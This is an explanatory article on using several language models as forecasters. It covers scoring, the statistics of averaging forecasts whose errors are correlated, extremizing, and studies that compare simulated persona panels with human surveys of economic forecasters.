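# Diversity of opinion among language models used as forecasters

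## How language models make forecasts, and what diversity means

A large language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time. It has learned from an enormous amount of writing which pieces tend to follow others. People also use these models to forecast, for example to estimate the probability of an election result or next month's inflation. They can easily ask one model the same question many times, ask models from several companies, or tell one model to answer as a panel of experts. The answers are often similar and supported by much the same arguments. This is a problem for anyone who consults several forecasters in the hope that their mistakes will partly cancel out, because shared mistakes do not cancel.

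A language model's forecast depends on the model itself, the wording of the request (the prompt), the evidence supplied with it and the settings that govern how the model picks its words. Here, "forecaster" means that whole combination, so one model with two different prompts counts as two forecasters. A panel is several forecasters, or one model playing several experts, answering the same question.

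### From a question to a probability

A forecast starts with a question whose answer can later be checked. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs tournaments for AI forecasters, which it calls bots. One question in its spring 2026 tournament was whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March. Each question has a resolution rule, which states what counts as a yes, the deadline, and which source decides the answer. Without this rule, two forecasters can disagree only because they read the question differently.

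Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, write a yes/no forecast as P(Z = 1 | I), the estimated probability that the outcome Z is yes, given only the information I available before the question resolves. If the evidence includes an article from after the event, or the model's training data includes the outcome, the test has what researchers call leakage and no longer measures foresight.

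A model's training data stop at some date, so a separate program then searches for recent news and adds it to the prompt. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) gave each model short summaries of 30 articles, from as far back as 60 days before the question opened. More elaborate systems break the question into sub-questions and search on each.

Evidence can fix most of the answer. ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with skilled humans, draws half its questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and shows forecasters the going price or crowd estimate. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, looked at models that ForecastBench had run both with and without that figure, on an index where 100 is perfect and a constant answer of 50% earns 50. Without the figure the models scored 51.5. With it they scored 68.1, which is still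 less than the 70.9 they would have earned by handing the figure back unchanged. Forecasters that have all read the same price will tend to agree, whatever else separates them. (Agreement with a price does not prove copying, as Dominus notes.)

The prompt then gives instructions for approaching the task. Metaculus entered 65 of its own bots in the spring tournament, all with the same prompt, and its *FutureEval Spring Results* print that prompt. It casts the model as a professional forecaster in a job interview. Before answering, the model must write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, one scenario that ends in no, and one that ends in yes. The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. These instructions are sensible, but they lead all 65 bots to reason through the same steps.

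The wording of a prompt alone can change accuracy considerably. Lu also asked models to write a script in which two famous forecasters discuss the event on the day it resolves. With this prompt and the same news articles, the error score of OpenAI's o3 rose from 0.135 to 0.199.

Finally, the model writes its reasons, called the rationale, and ends with a line giving a probability, which a short program extracts. The model picks each word partly at random, so a second run produces a different rationale and often a different probability.

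### Training and temperature

Most current models go through similar training stages. Pretraining adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next piece of text well across a vast collection of writing. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on examples of good replies, which turns it into an assistant. Finally, preference optimization makes the model more likely to give answers that people prefer, or that a reward model (a second model that imitates people's judgements) scores highly. Two common methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

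Temperature is a setting that the user or provider chooses when running the model. At each step the model gives every candidate piece of text a score z, and the software picks one with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose "60" scores one point higher than "70" as the next piece. At T = 1 the model writes "60" about 2.7 times as often as "70". This ratio rises to about 7.4 at T = 0.5 and falls to about 1.6 at T = 2. Raising the temperature therefore makes the answers more varied without changing the scores or adding information about the question.

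### Scoring, and how good the forecasters are

The standard measure of accuracy for yes/no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, averaged over all questions:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. Overconfidence worsens the average score. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average, while a forecast of 90% scores 0.25.

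By autumn 2026 the best AI forecasters were roughly level with skilled humans. On ForecastBench's index, the best specialised systems scored 68.8, superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) 68.9, ordinary people 62.8, and general models without special tuning a little over 61 (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in Metaculus's summer tournament a team of ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a gap well within chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been 20 points.

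The Metaculus result is stronger evidence than the ForecastBench result because humans and bots answered the same questions in the same season. ForecastBench's superforecasters last answered in 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the statistical link between their forecasts and newer questions weakens with time. Good Judgment makes that objection more forcefully in *Not So Fast*, but it sells human superforecasts and so has a financial interest in the answer.

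### Why people ask more than once

The bots that matched the professionals did so as a team. They did less well individually, and four of the ten professionals beat every bot, according to Wilson.

One reason to combine forecasts is that any single answer contains some luck. Lu put each question to each model five times, in separate calls with the same prompt, and averaged the results to reduce that noise. Metaculus's own bots also forecast five times per question. The squared penalty is another reason. Suppose two runs give 60% and 80%, and the event happens. Their scores are 0.16 and 0.04, or 0.10 on average, while the averaged forecast of 70% scores 0.09. An averaged forecast never scores worse than the average of the individual scores, and its advantage grows as the forecasts get further apart. It can easily score worse than the best individual forecast.

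*AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of eleven Metaculus analyses, reports that 86% of surveyed prize winners in the autumn 2025 bot tournament combined several forecasts. It recommends three to seven varied runs from more than one family of models. Adding more forecasts does not help by itself. By Wilson's count, a team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament finished 12 points per question behind the professionals, presumably because it included many weak forecasters.

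Analysts who would once have convened a panel of people also use AI forecasts because they are cheaper. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Some analysts present AI forecasts alongside human ones. *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), by Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, shows probabilities from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI forecasting companies, along with the AI systems' reasons.

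Others have the model stand in for the experts. They prompt it to adopt a persona, which is a described person or role such as a labour economist or a retired diplomat, and repeat the question with a different persona each time. They want a range of views as well as a number. Harford makes a related point about human exercises, which are valuable partly because they bring experts and decision makers together to think a problem through. The early evidence on whether personas improve accuracy is discouraging, but there is little of it. *AI forecasting in 2026* mentions one prize winner who called them a mistake, and two small Metaculus trials that found little or no improvement.

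### Different numbers, different reasons, different errors

Diversity in a panel of forecasters can mean that their estimates, their rationales, or their errors differ. The spread of the estimates is usually measured by the standard deviation or the interquartile range. Rationales differ when they rest on different facts or arguments, and errors differ when one forecaster makes mistakes that another does not. Each kind of diversity can arise among repeated answers from one model (within-model diversity) or among separate models (between-model diversity).

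An invented example shows how much these can differ. Forecasters are asked how many container ships will dock at the port of Halvik in March, by the port authority's count. Traffic has grown all winter, but the growth then stops and the count is 400. Three panels of four forecasters might have answered as follows.

| What differs | Estimates | Rationales | Errors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
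| Numbers | 420, 460, 500, 540 | All project the winter's growth forward, at different rates | +20, +60, +100, +140 | 480 |
| Reasons | 478, 480, 480, 482 | A new crane; fuller timetables; a weak currency; a trade deal | +78, +80, +80, +82 | 480 |
| Errors | 394, 398, 402, 406 | All average the counts for earlier Marches, over slightly different spans of years | −6, −2, +2, +6 | 400 |

The panel with different numbers has a standard deviation of about 45 ships, roughly thirty times that of the panel with different reasons, yet both averages miss by 80. All eight forecasters assumed that the growth would last, and averaging can't remove a bias they all share. A reader might well take the four arguments about cranes, timetables, currency and trade for independent confirmation, although they all lead to the same wrong assumption.

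The panel with different errors looks the least diverse. Its members use one method and their estimates are within 12 ships of one another, but the estimates fall on both sides of the truth and their average is exactly right. The estimates must still differ at least a little, because identical estimates have identical errors. The size of the spread has to be judged against the distance to the truth, and nobody knows that distance in advance.

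Yes/no questions make differences between forecasters' errors even harder to see. If the answer turns out to be yes, forecasts of 30% and 90% are both too low, and no forecast can be too high. The differences then show up only over many questions, when one forecaster is far off on questions that another got nearly right.

Xu and colleagues warn that models can reach conclusions that their preceding steps do not support, so a model's written rationale may not be what produced its forecast. Two models may give different arguments for an estimate that both drew from the same pattern in their training data.

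Users can compare a panel's numbers and rationales as soon as the models answer, but they can measure errors only once outcomes are known. Builders of tournament bots get those outcomes within months and can use them to choose models. For example, Metaculus reports that the best-placed open-source bot of spring 2026 included Grok because its forecasts correlate only weakly with those of the other models. An analyst who asks a simulated panel about 2040 has no such record for that question and can see only how far the numbers and arguments differ.

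## How correlated errors limit an averaged forecast

### What disagreement is worth

Disagreement among forecasts reduces the error of their average by an amount that anyone can calculate before the event. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) derived this result for groups of neural networks in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, but the algebra applies to any numerical forecasts under squared error. Researchers call it the ambiguity decomposition, after their word for disagreement.

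Call the forecasts f₁ to f_N, their average f̄ and the outcome o. Each forecaster's error has two parts, the distance from that forecast to the average and the distance from the average to the outcome:

f_i − o = (f_i − f̄) + (f̄ − o)

Squaring both sides gives

(f_i − o)² = (f_i − f̄)² + (f̄ − o)² + 2(f_i − f̄)(f̄ − o)

Now average this over all the forecasters. The last term disappears, because the forecasts above f̄ and those below it cancel exactly. Rearranging the rest gives

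(f̄ − o)² = (1/N) Σ (f_i − o)² − (1/N) Σ (f_i − f̄)²

The squared error of the averaged forecast equals the mean squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance around the average.

If three models forecast 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 for an event that happens, their squared errors are 0.25, 0.16 and 0.09, with a mean of 0.1667. The forecasts lie 0.1, 0 and 0.1 from their average of 0.6, so their spread, the mean squared distance from that average, is 0.02/3, or 0.0067. Subtracting the spread from the mean squared error gives 0.16, the squared error of the average forecast. If the event does not happen, the models' mean squared error is 0.3667 and the average forecast's is 0.36. Averaging again reduces the error by 0.0067, because the spread does not depend on the outcome.

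If every member gives the same forecast, the spread is zero and averaging gains nothing. Krogh and Vedelsby note that a million identical networks hold no more information than one. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues write out the identity for a panel of language models in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), and note that it extends to the logarithmic score, which Metaculus uses.

More disagreement does not by itself improve the averaged forecast, because the two terms on the right of the formula are connected. Suppose the three forecasters above exaggerate their differences and answer 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The spread rises ninefold, to 0.06, but the members' mean squared error rises by the same absolute amount, to 0.22, so the average still scores 0.16.

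Adding random noise to individual forecasts makes their average slightly less accurate. If each of ten forecasters adds an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, the members' mean squared error rises by 0.010 on average and their spread by only 0.009, so the squared error of the averaged forecast rises by 0.001. Raising the temperature therefore does not by itself make the average of a model's answers more accurate. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) accordingly defines useful diversity as weakly correlated errors.

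### Shared bias and shared noise

Separating forecasters' mistakes from luck helps show how correlation limits the gain from averaging. Suppose an event has a true probability p, the forecast someone would make if they used all the available information perfectly. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, call this concept controversial and build their theory on outcomes instead. It is still convenient for working out which errors averaging can remove.

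Write each forecast as

f_i = p + b + e_i

Here b is the bias shared by the whole panel. The remaining error e_i is noise with mean zero and standard deviation s, and r is the correlation between any two forecasters' noise across questions.

Averaging leaves b untouched. The variance of the averaged noise is the sum of N individual variances, each s², and N(N − 1) covariances, each rs², all divided by N². The expected squared distance between the averaged forecast and the true probability is therefore

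b² + s²(1 + (N − 1)r)/N

For example, ten forecasters might each have a bias of 0.10 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.15. If their noise is uncorrelated, the expected squared error of their average forecast is 0.0100 + 0.00225 = 0.01225, a typical miss of about 11 percentage points. If the noise has a correlation of 0.7, the expected squared error is 0.0100 + 0.0164 = 0.0264, a typical miss of about 16 points. A single forecaster would typically miss by about 18 points.

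| Forecasters averaged | Expected squared error, r = 0 | Expected squared error, r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0325 | 0.0325 |
| 10 | 0.0123 | 0.0264 |
| 100 | 0.0102 | 0.0258 |
| No limit | 0.0100 | 0.0258 |

Averaging ten forecasters with uncorrelated errors removes 62% of a single forecaster's expected squared error, while averaging ten with correlated errors removes 19%. Increasing the correlated panel from ten to a hundred barely reduces the error further. Even for the uncorrelated panel, the expected squared error cannot fall below the squared bias of 0.01.

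These figures leave out the randomness of the events themselves. The expected Brier score is p(1 − p), where p is the event's true probability, plus the squared distance in the table. On events with a true probability of 50%, even a perfect forecaster would average 0.25, and the two panels of ten would average about 0.262 and 0.276. A real difference in quality can therefore look small in the published scores, and it takes many questions to detect.

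On any one question, shared noise looks just like shared bias, since in both cases the whole panel is off in the same direction. Over many questions, bias recurs in the same direction, while shared noise makes the panel too high on some and too low on others. Someone with the panel's track record can measure a bias and, if it persists, subtract it from future forecasts, but they can't subtract shared noise because its direction on the next question is unknown.

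Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gives an example of shared bias. On 568 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all gave too high a probability of "yes", by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points on average. A user who averaged the three would still have been 11 points too high. (These are older models, and the size of the bias may well be different in current ones.)

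The models in a panel can share a bias towards 50% rather than towards "yes" or "no". Their forecasts are then too high on unlikely events and too low on likely ones. These errors could average to zero over all questions, so an analyst who looked only at the average error would miss the bias.

### The effective number of forecasters

A more intuitive way to express the cost of correlation is to ask how many independent forecasters would reduce noise as much as the actual panel does. Independent forecasters leave a noise variance of s²/n. Setting this equal to s²(1 + (N − 1)r)/N and solving for n gives the effective number of forecasters:

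N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

Ten forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to 10/7.3, or about 1.4, independent ones. As the number of forecasters N grows, the effective number approaches a ceiling of 1/r, where r is the correlation. This ceiling is 10 at a correlation of 0.1, about 3.3 at 0.3, and about 1.4 at 0.7. At 0.7, ten forecasters are therefore nearly as useful as a thousand.

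In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) looked for this ceiling by having copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model released in 2024, trade in a simulated prediction market on two-option questions about common misconceptions. The copies' errors had a correlation of roughly 0.7. With 5, 10, 20 or 40 copies, the effective number stayed between 1.4 and 1.5, and the market picked the right option 66% to 70% of the time, compared with 70% for a single copy. These were quiz questions with settled answers, so the experiment shows how the formula works in practice but doesn't establish a correlation for forecasts of future events.

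Begin and colleagues borrowed the formula from survey sampling, where statisticians use it for people who live in the same village or attend the same school. It assumes that all the forecasters are equally noisy and that every pair has the same correlation. The second assumption matters less for a simple average, because if the noise levels are equal, using the average pairwise correlation in the formula gives the right answer.

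An independent forecaster helps more when the weights can be chosen. If nine of ten forecasters are copies of one another and the tenth is equally noisy but independent, a simple average gives the copies nine tenths of the weight and is only as accurate as an average of 1.2 independent forecasters. Giving half the weight to the copies together and half to the tenth raises this to 2. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) learn weights of this kind from past questions and report that adding models does not consistently improve the result.

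The effective number does not account for bias, so a panel equivalent to ten independent forecasters can still be badly wrong. It also rises when the members simply become noisier. Suppose ten forecasters start with noise of 0.15 and a correlation of 0.7, and each then adds independent noise of the same size. The correlation falls to 0.35 and the effective number rises from 1.4 to 2.4, but the noise variance of the averaged forecast also rises, from 0.0164 to 0.0187. A lower correlation is therefore good news only if the members have kept their accuracy, so readers need both figures to judge a panel.

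### Extremizing and shared evidence

Averaging can also produce a forecast that is too cautious. Suppose five forecasters begin at 50%, and each then finds a different piece of evidence that moves them to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who had seen all five pieces should be much more confident than that.

The calculation is easiest in odds. A probability of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, so each piece of evidence multiplied the original even odds by 7/3. If the five pieces are independent, meaning that one would not help predict another once the outcome is known, together they multiply the odds by (7/3)⁵, or about 69, which gives a probability of 98.6%. If all five forecasters read the same article, there is only one piece of evidence and the right answer is still 70%.

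Moving an averaged probability away from 50% for this reason is called extremizing. A common formula is

f̄ᵃ / (f̄ᵃ + (1 − f̄)ᵃ)

The exponent a sets the strength of the adjustment. With a = 1 nothing changes, and with a = 5 an average of 0.7 becomes 0.986.

Extremizing has a good record with human forecasters. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested a method with one adjustable parameter on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts. The method beat several widely used ways of combining forecasts. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron and colleagues, 2014) explains why such adjustments help. One reason, described above, is that each forecaster allows for their own ignorance, and the average is just as cautious even though the group as a whole knows more than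 any one member.

The other reason is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the right answer is 95%, a forecaster can be 30 points too low but at most 5 points too high. Three forecasters whose errors are symmetrical in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) might answer 72%, 95% and 99.3%. Their average is 89%, which is too close to the middle, while their median is 95%. This can happen even when the forecasters share all their evidence. Using the median avoids this problem but doesn't correct for the forecasters' individual caution.

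How far to extremize depends on how much evidence the forecasters share, which cannot be inferred from their probabilities alone. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar show this with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, two forecasters each see one flip come up heads, and both correctly put the probability of the two-headed coin at 2/3. Given these same two reports, the combined forecast should be 2/3 if they saw the same flip and 4/5 if they saw separate flips.

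Suppose the forecasters start from 50%, and their evidence is normally distributed and equally correlated for a given outcome. Between those extremes, the right exponent a is then the effective number of forecasters, N/(1 + (N − 1)r), where r is now the correlation of the evidence. For five forecasts of 0.7, a correlation of 0.3 gives 0.87 and a correlation of 0.7 gives 0.75. Treating the second panel as independent gives 0.986, which is 23 points too high, while leaving the average at 0.7 is only 5 points too low. Because the penalty for an error grows with its square, extremizing a panel that shares most of its evidence as if it were independent worsens the score far more than the right exponent could improve it.

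Shared evidence can even mean that the average is already too extreme. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) give an example in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* that can be applied to whether a borrower will default. Two experts start from 50%, and each sees the records of two earlier borrowers. One sees two defaults and reports 75%. The other sees one default and one repayment and reports 50%. The average is 62.5%.

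If the experts saw four different borrowers, three of them defaulted, and the right forecast is 67%. If one defaulting borrower appeared in both experts' files, the simple average counts that default twice. There were only three borrowers, two of whom defaulted, so the right forecast is 60%.

Lichtendahl and colleagues also argue that extremizing should push the average away from the base rate (how often such events normally happen), and that this rate is often far from 50%. Suppose it rains on one day in ten in Phoenix, and two forecasters with independent evidence both put tomorrow's chance at 30%. Each has found a reason to expect a higher chance of rain than usual, and together their evidence justifies a forecast of about 62%. A formula that pushes away from 50% would instead move the forecast below 30%.

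Language models have learned from much of the same writing, and developers often give them the same news articles, so it is hard to justify extremizing their forecasts (moving them away from 50%) as though the models were independent experts. But extremizing can also correct for hedging. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, found that language models hedge, so that a model may answer 60% when the right probability is about 85%. They extremize the final probability to correct this, and they suspect that preference optimization causes the hedging.

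That correction looks like extremizing, but it is justified by a bias in each forecast. It would therefore help a single model too, and its size should not grow with the number of models. The safest approach is to fit the exponent on resolved questions, both for one model and for the panel. If both need the same adjustment, the cause is probably hedging, but if the panel needs a larger one, its forecasts probably draw on some different information. Either way, an exponent that worked for a human crowd is a poor guide for a panel of language models.

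### Why agreement looks like certainty

Correlated panels are easy to trust too much. In the two panels of ten forecasters described above, with a bias of 0.10 and noise of 0.15, correlation raises the error of the average but also pulls the members' answers closer together. The expected spread is s²(1 − r)(N − 1)/N, which falls as r rises.

| Panel of ten | Typical spread (standard deviation) | Typical error of the average |
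|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated noise | 14 points | 11 points |
| Correlation of 0.7 | 8 points | 16 points |

The correlated panel looks more certain but is less accurate. The usual formula for a standard error, which divides the standard deviation by the square root of ten, gives this panel a margin of less than 3 points, but its typical error is about six times as large.

The figures follow from the ambiguity decomposition, in which the average forecast's expected squared error equals the members' expected squared error minus their spread. The members' expected squared error is 0.0325 in both panels, so the average has a smaller error in the panel with the larger spread.

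A wide spread is still a useful warning. Since the squared error of the average cannot be negative, the members' mean squared error must be at least as large as their spread. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that this inference works in only one direction. If forecasts differ widely, some must be badly wrong, but close agreement does not show that they are right, as in the Halvik example.

Unanimous yes/no answers are an extreme case. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of AI advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If 14 such advisers made independent mistakes, all of them would be wrong together about once in 20 million questions. The simulation gives each adviser a hidden score that determines whether its answer is right. With a correlation of 0.2 between these scores, all 14 are wrong about once in 2,000 questions, and with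 a correlation of 0.5, about once in 67. A user who assumes the advisers are independent will therefore badly underestimate the chance of a unanimous mistake. The simulation does not measure the correlation between real models.

Disagreement about an event's probability is also different from uncertainty about the event. Ten forecasts of exactly 50% have no spread, yet they describe an event that could easily go either way. The probabilities themselves indicate how uncertain the event is, but judging how reliable they are requires a track record.

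### The shared outcome in measured correlations

The correlation between forecasters' errors therefore matters, but the obvious way to measure it is misleading. If a researcher subtracts the outcome (1 or 0) from each forecast on a set of resolved questions and then correlates two models' errors, the correlation will usually be high even if the models have no mistakes in common.

The reason is that both errors contain the same outcome. For two forecasters with no bias,

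f₁ − o = (p − o) + e₁

f₂ − o = (p − o) + e₂

The term p − o is luck, the gap between the true probability and what happened to occur. It is identical for both forecasters. Its variance is p(1 − p), so if the noise terms are independent and p is the same on every question, the correlation of the measured errors is

p(1 − p) / (p(1 − p) + s²)

With true probabilities of 0.5 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the correlation between two forecasters' measured errors is 0.25/0.26, or 0.96, even though their own mistakes are uncorrelated. Better forecasters look worse on this measure because they add less noise, so more of their measured error comes from chance in the outcomes, which affects them both equally. Two perfect forecasters would have a correlation of 1.

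With a correlation of 0.96, ten such forecasters count as only 1.04 independent ones under the formula for the effective number. Averaging them improves the expected Brier score only from 0.260 to 0.251, because most of that score is due to luck, which no forecaster can remove. But the forecasters do not duplicate one another, since averaging removes nine tenths of the error that they themselves contribute.

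Spiro's study has this problem. It defines error as the forecast minus the outcome and reports an average correlation of 0.77 among its three models. It compares this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for members of human crowds, taken from earlier research, and concludes that the models amount to a single oracle with noise. But the invented forecasters above, who share no mistakes, have a higher correlation of 0.96. The human range also comes from different questions, where luck may have accounted for a quite different share of the error.

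The published scores allow a rough correction. The Metaculus community's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.084 on Spiro's questions. If those forecasts were as good as possible, the whole 0.084 would come from chance in how the questions resolved. The models' errors had a variance of about 0.16, which is their Brier score minus their squared bias. If the models' own mistakes were independent, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.084/0.16, or roughly 0.5. The actual correlation of 0.77 is well above this, so the models do seem to share mistakes.

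Removing the luck from both the shared part of the error and the total leaves a correlation of about 0.5 between the models' own mistakes. Three models would then be worth about 1.5 independent forecasters, compared with 1.2 with the raw correlation. This is only an estimate, and part of the remaining correlation probably comes from missing information, since the models had only the question and its background text, while the human forecasters could follow the news.

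The most reliable fix is to measure the correlation between human forecasters on the same questions as the models, at the same time and with the same formula, so that luck affects both groups. The comparison is still imperfect if one group is much noisier than the other, because extra noise lowers the correlation. Researchers should therefore report each group's accuracy alongside its correlation.

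Another fix is to replace the outcome with a good estimate of the true probability, such as a market price or the average of a strong human team, and correlate the models' departures from that estimate. The estimate must come from outside the panel, and any error in it creates a smaller version of the same problem. For example, if the market price is off by 0.05 on average and the models have independent noise of 0.1, their departures from the price will still have a correlation of 0.2. The fix also fails if the models have seen the price.

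Correlating the forecasts themselves, without using the outcomes, picks up shared skill, because two good forecasters will both give high probabilities to likely events and low ones to unlikely events. Aitchison and colleagues use a different measure that also needs no outcomes. This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two forecasts are on each question. It avoids the problem of shared luck but, like the spread, cannot distinguish useful information from noise, so they also compare the scores of the combined forecasts.

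With enough resolved questions, a statistical model can estimate the parts separately. The model in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) divides forecasting performance into bias, information and noise. Information is the variation in forecasts that tracks outcomes, and noise is the remaining variation.

The problem arises only for events that depend partly on chance. Begin and colleagues correlated right and wrong answers to quiz questions, whose correct answers were settled beforehand. Their agents tended to fail together on hard questions, and that kind of correlation does limit what a vote can achieve. Their figure of about 0.7 can go straight into the formula for the effective number, but Spiro's 0.77 cannot, although the two appear to measure the same thing.

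## Simulated expert panels compared with human panels

Researchers have put the same questions to real experts and to panels of simulated personas in economics, cybersecurity, climate science and philosophy. The average answers are often close, but the simulated experts usually agree with one another far more than the real ones do.

### Two surveys of professional forecasters

Every quarter, the European Central Bank asks nearly sixty professional forecasters to predict inflation, economic growth and unemployment in the euro area. In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to simulate 50 rounds of this survey, from early 2013 to mid-2025. They selected 2,368 personas from PersonaHub, a public collection of about 370 million short descriptions of experts. In each round, GPT-4o answered once as each persona and 100 times without a persona.

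The table shows the average error of each panel's median forecast in the rounds up to 2023, and the typical spread among its members across all rounds. Figures are in percentage points, and the simulated panel is listed first.

| Forecast | Error of the median | Standard deviation | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, current year | 0.20 / 0.19 | 0.030 / 0.164 | 0.000 / 0.200 |
| Inflation, next year | 0.95 / 1.00 | 0.041 / 0.243 | 0.000 / 0.300 |
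| Growth, two years ahead | 0.60 / 0.90 | 0.042 / 0.262 | 0.000 / 0.300 |
| Unemployment, current year | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.047 / 0.194 | 0.050 / 0.177 |
| Unemployment, long term | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.024 / 0.582 | 0.000 / 0.700 |

The two panels were about equally accurate. GPT-4o may have learned some of the outcomes up to 2023 during training, so the six rounds from 2024 and 2025 are a fairer test. Accuracy was still comparable in those rounds, although the humans did much better on current-year inflation (an error of 0.01 against 0.10) and the personas did better on current-year unemployment (0.05 against 0.15).

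The personas' forecasts varied much less than the human panel's. An interquartile range of 0.000 means that in at least half of the rounds, the middle half of the 2,368 personas gave the same figure. Ties are likely when people and models answer to one decimal place, but the personas' standard deviation, which also reflects outlying answers, was less than a fifth of the human panel's for current-year inflation.

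The ambiguity decomposition shows that such a panel gains little from its size. In a typical round, averaging all 2,368 personas' forecasts of current-year inflation, instead of using one persona's forecast, reduces the expected squared error by about 0.0009, the square of 0.030. Averaging the human forecasts reduces it by about 0.027, thirty times as much.

The personas did not improve accuracy either. The average error with and without them differed by 0.01 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.31).

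Two features of the design may have limited the personas' effect. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, had screened out biographies that expressed an opinion, including phrases such as "skeptical of" or "optimistic about". This excluded cranks, but it also removed the descriptions most likely to imply an unusual forecast. It is hard to tell whether an economist expects inflation of 1.8% or 2.1% from knowing that they study how euro-area and US business cycles line up. The prompt also demanded bare numbers, so GPT-4o could not write out an argument from the persona's point of view. This restriction is probably not the whole explanation, because Iadisernia and Camassa saw similar behaviour in early trials with o3-mini, which reasons before it answers.

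In *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2025) had already tried the same thing with the American survey, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs with about forty participants. They looked up the real participants' degrees, job titles and employers, wrote a persona for each, and had GPT-4o mini answer the surveys from 1999 to 2023. For real GDP and unemployment, the simulated forecasts were more accurate than the human ones in 63% to 81% of the surveys. In 2024, after the training data ended, the human median was often more accurate, but that test covers only four quarters.

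Hansen and colleagues report that personas helped. Without them, the error for real GDP rose by 4% to 15%. But across all the variables they simulated, most of the changes from removing the personas were not statistically significant, so the disagreement with the Bank of Italy result is small. The two studies are consistent with personas having a small benefit or none.

The American and ECB simulations differ more in the spread of their forecasts. In the American simulation, the human and simulated forecasts sometimes had almost identical distributions, as with unemployment one quarter ahead in the third quarter of 2008. In 2020, real GDP forecasts were unusually spread out within both panels. For other variables and quarters, the human and simulated distributions were clearly different, and Hansen and colleagues found no simple pattern. Models simulating economists therefore don't always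 produce the near-unanimity seen in the ECB simulation.

### Does the prompt itself compress the spread?

Both teams gave every persona the latest official figures and the median forecasts from the previous survey. The ECB prompt also included the bank's full policy statement. In the simulation of January 2013, for instance, every persona read that inflation had been 2.2% in December, that the last survey's median forecast for 2013 was 1.8%, and that the ECB expected inflation to fall below 2% during the year.

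A shared starting point can greatly reduce the spread of answers. Suppose the personas' own estimates varied as much as the human forecasters' do, and each answer was a weighted average of the persona's own estimate and last round's median. The median would need a weight of about 82% to reduce the standard deviation from 0.164 to 0.030. Human forecasters can look up the same median, but evidently they rely on it much less.

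Some indirect evidence suggests that GPT-4o relied heavily on the previous median. In Iadisernia and Camassa's comparisons up to 2023, the simulated and human forecasts tied exactly in accuracy 84% of the time for long-term inflation and 94% of the time for core inflation (which excludes energy and food). A model that repeated the previous median would produce many such ties, because long-term forecasts barely change from one quarter to the next, but so would a model that simply gave the ECB's 2% target.

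Hansen and colleagues tested how much these inputs matter for accuracy by removing them one after another. Removing both the personas and the latest official figures raised the error for real GDP by 8% to 37%. Removing the past medians as well raised it by 53% to 757%. The 757% increase is so large partly because the model then had no current information. The test shows that past medians are valuable to a model without other current information, but not how much they add when it also has the official figures.

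None of these tests measured the spread. The American prompt also contained past medians, yet its simulated forecasts sometimes varied as much as the human ones, so the medians alone do not make all the simulated forecasters give the same answer. To settle the question, someone would have to rerun the ECB simulation without the medians, and then without the official figures, recording spread and accuracy each time. Iadisernia and Camassa leave this to future work. If the spread grew while the median stayed accurate, the shared figures had been suppressing useful disagreement. If the spread grew but accuracy fell, the extra spread might be little more than guesswork.

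### Nine cybersecurity experts and five personas

Inflation forecasts can eventually be checked against actual inflation. Simulated panels are more tempting for quantities that nobody can observe, because the usual alternative is a slow and expensive panel of specialists.

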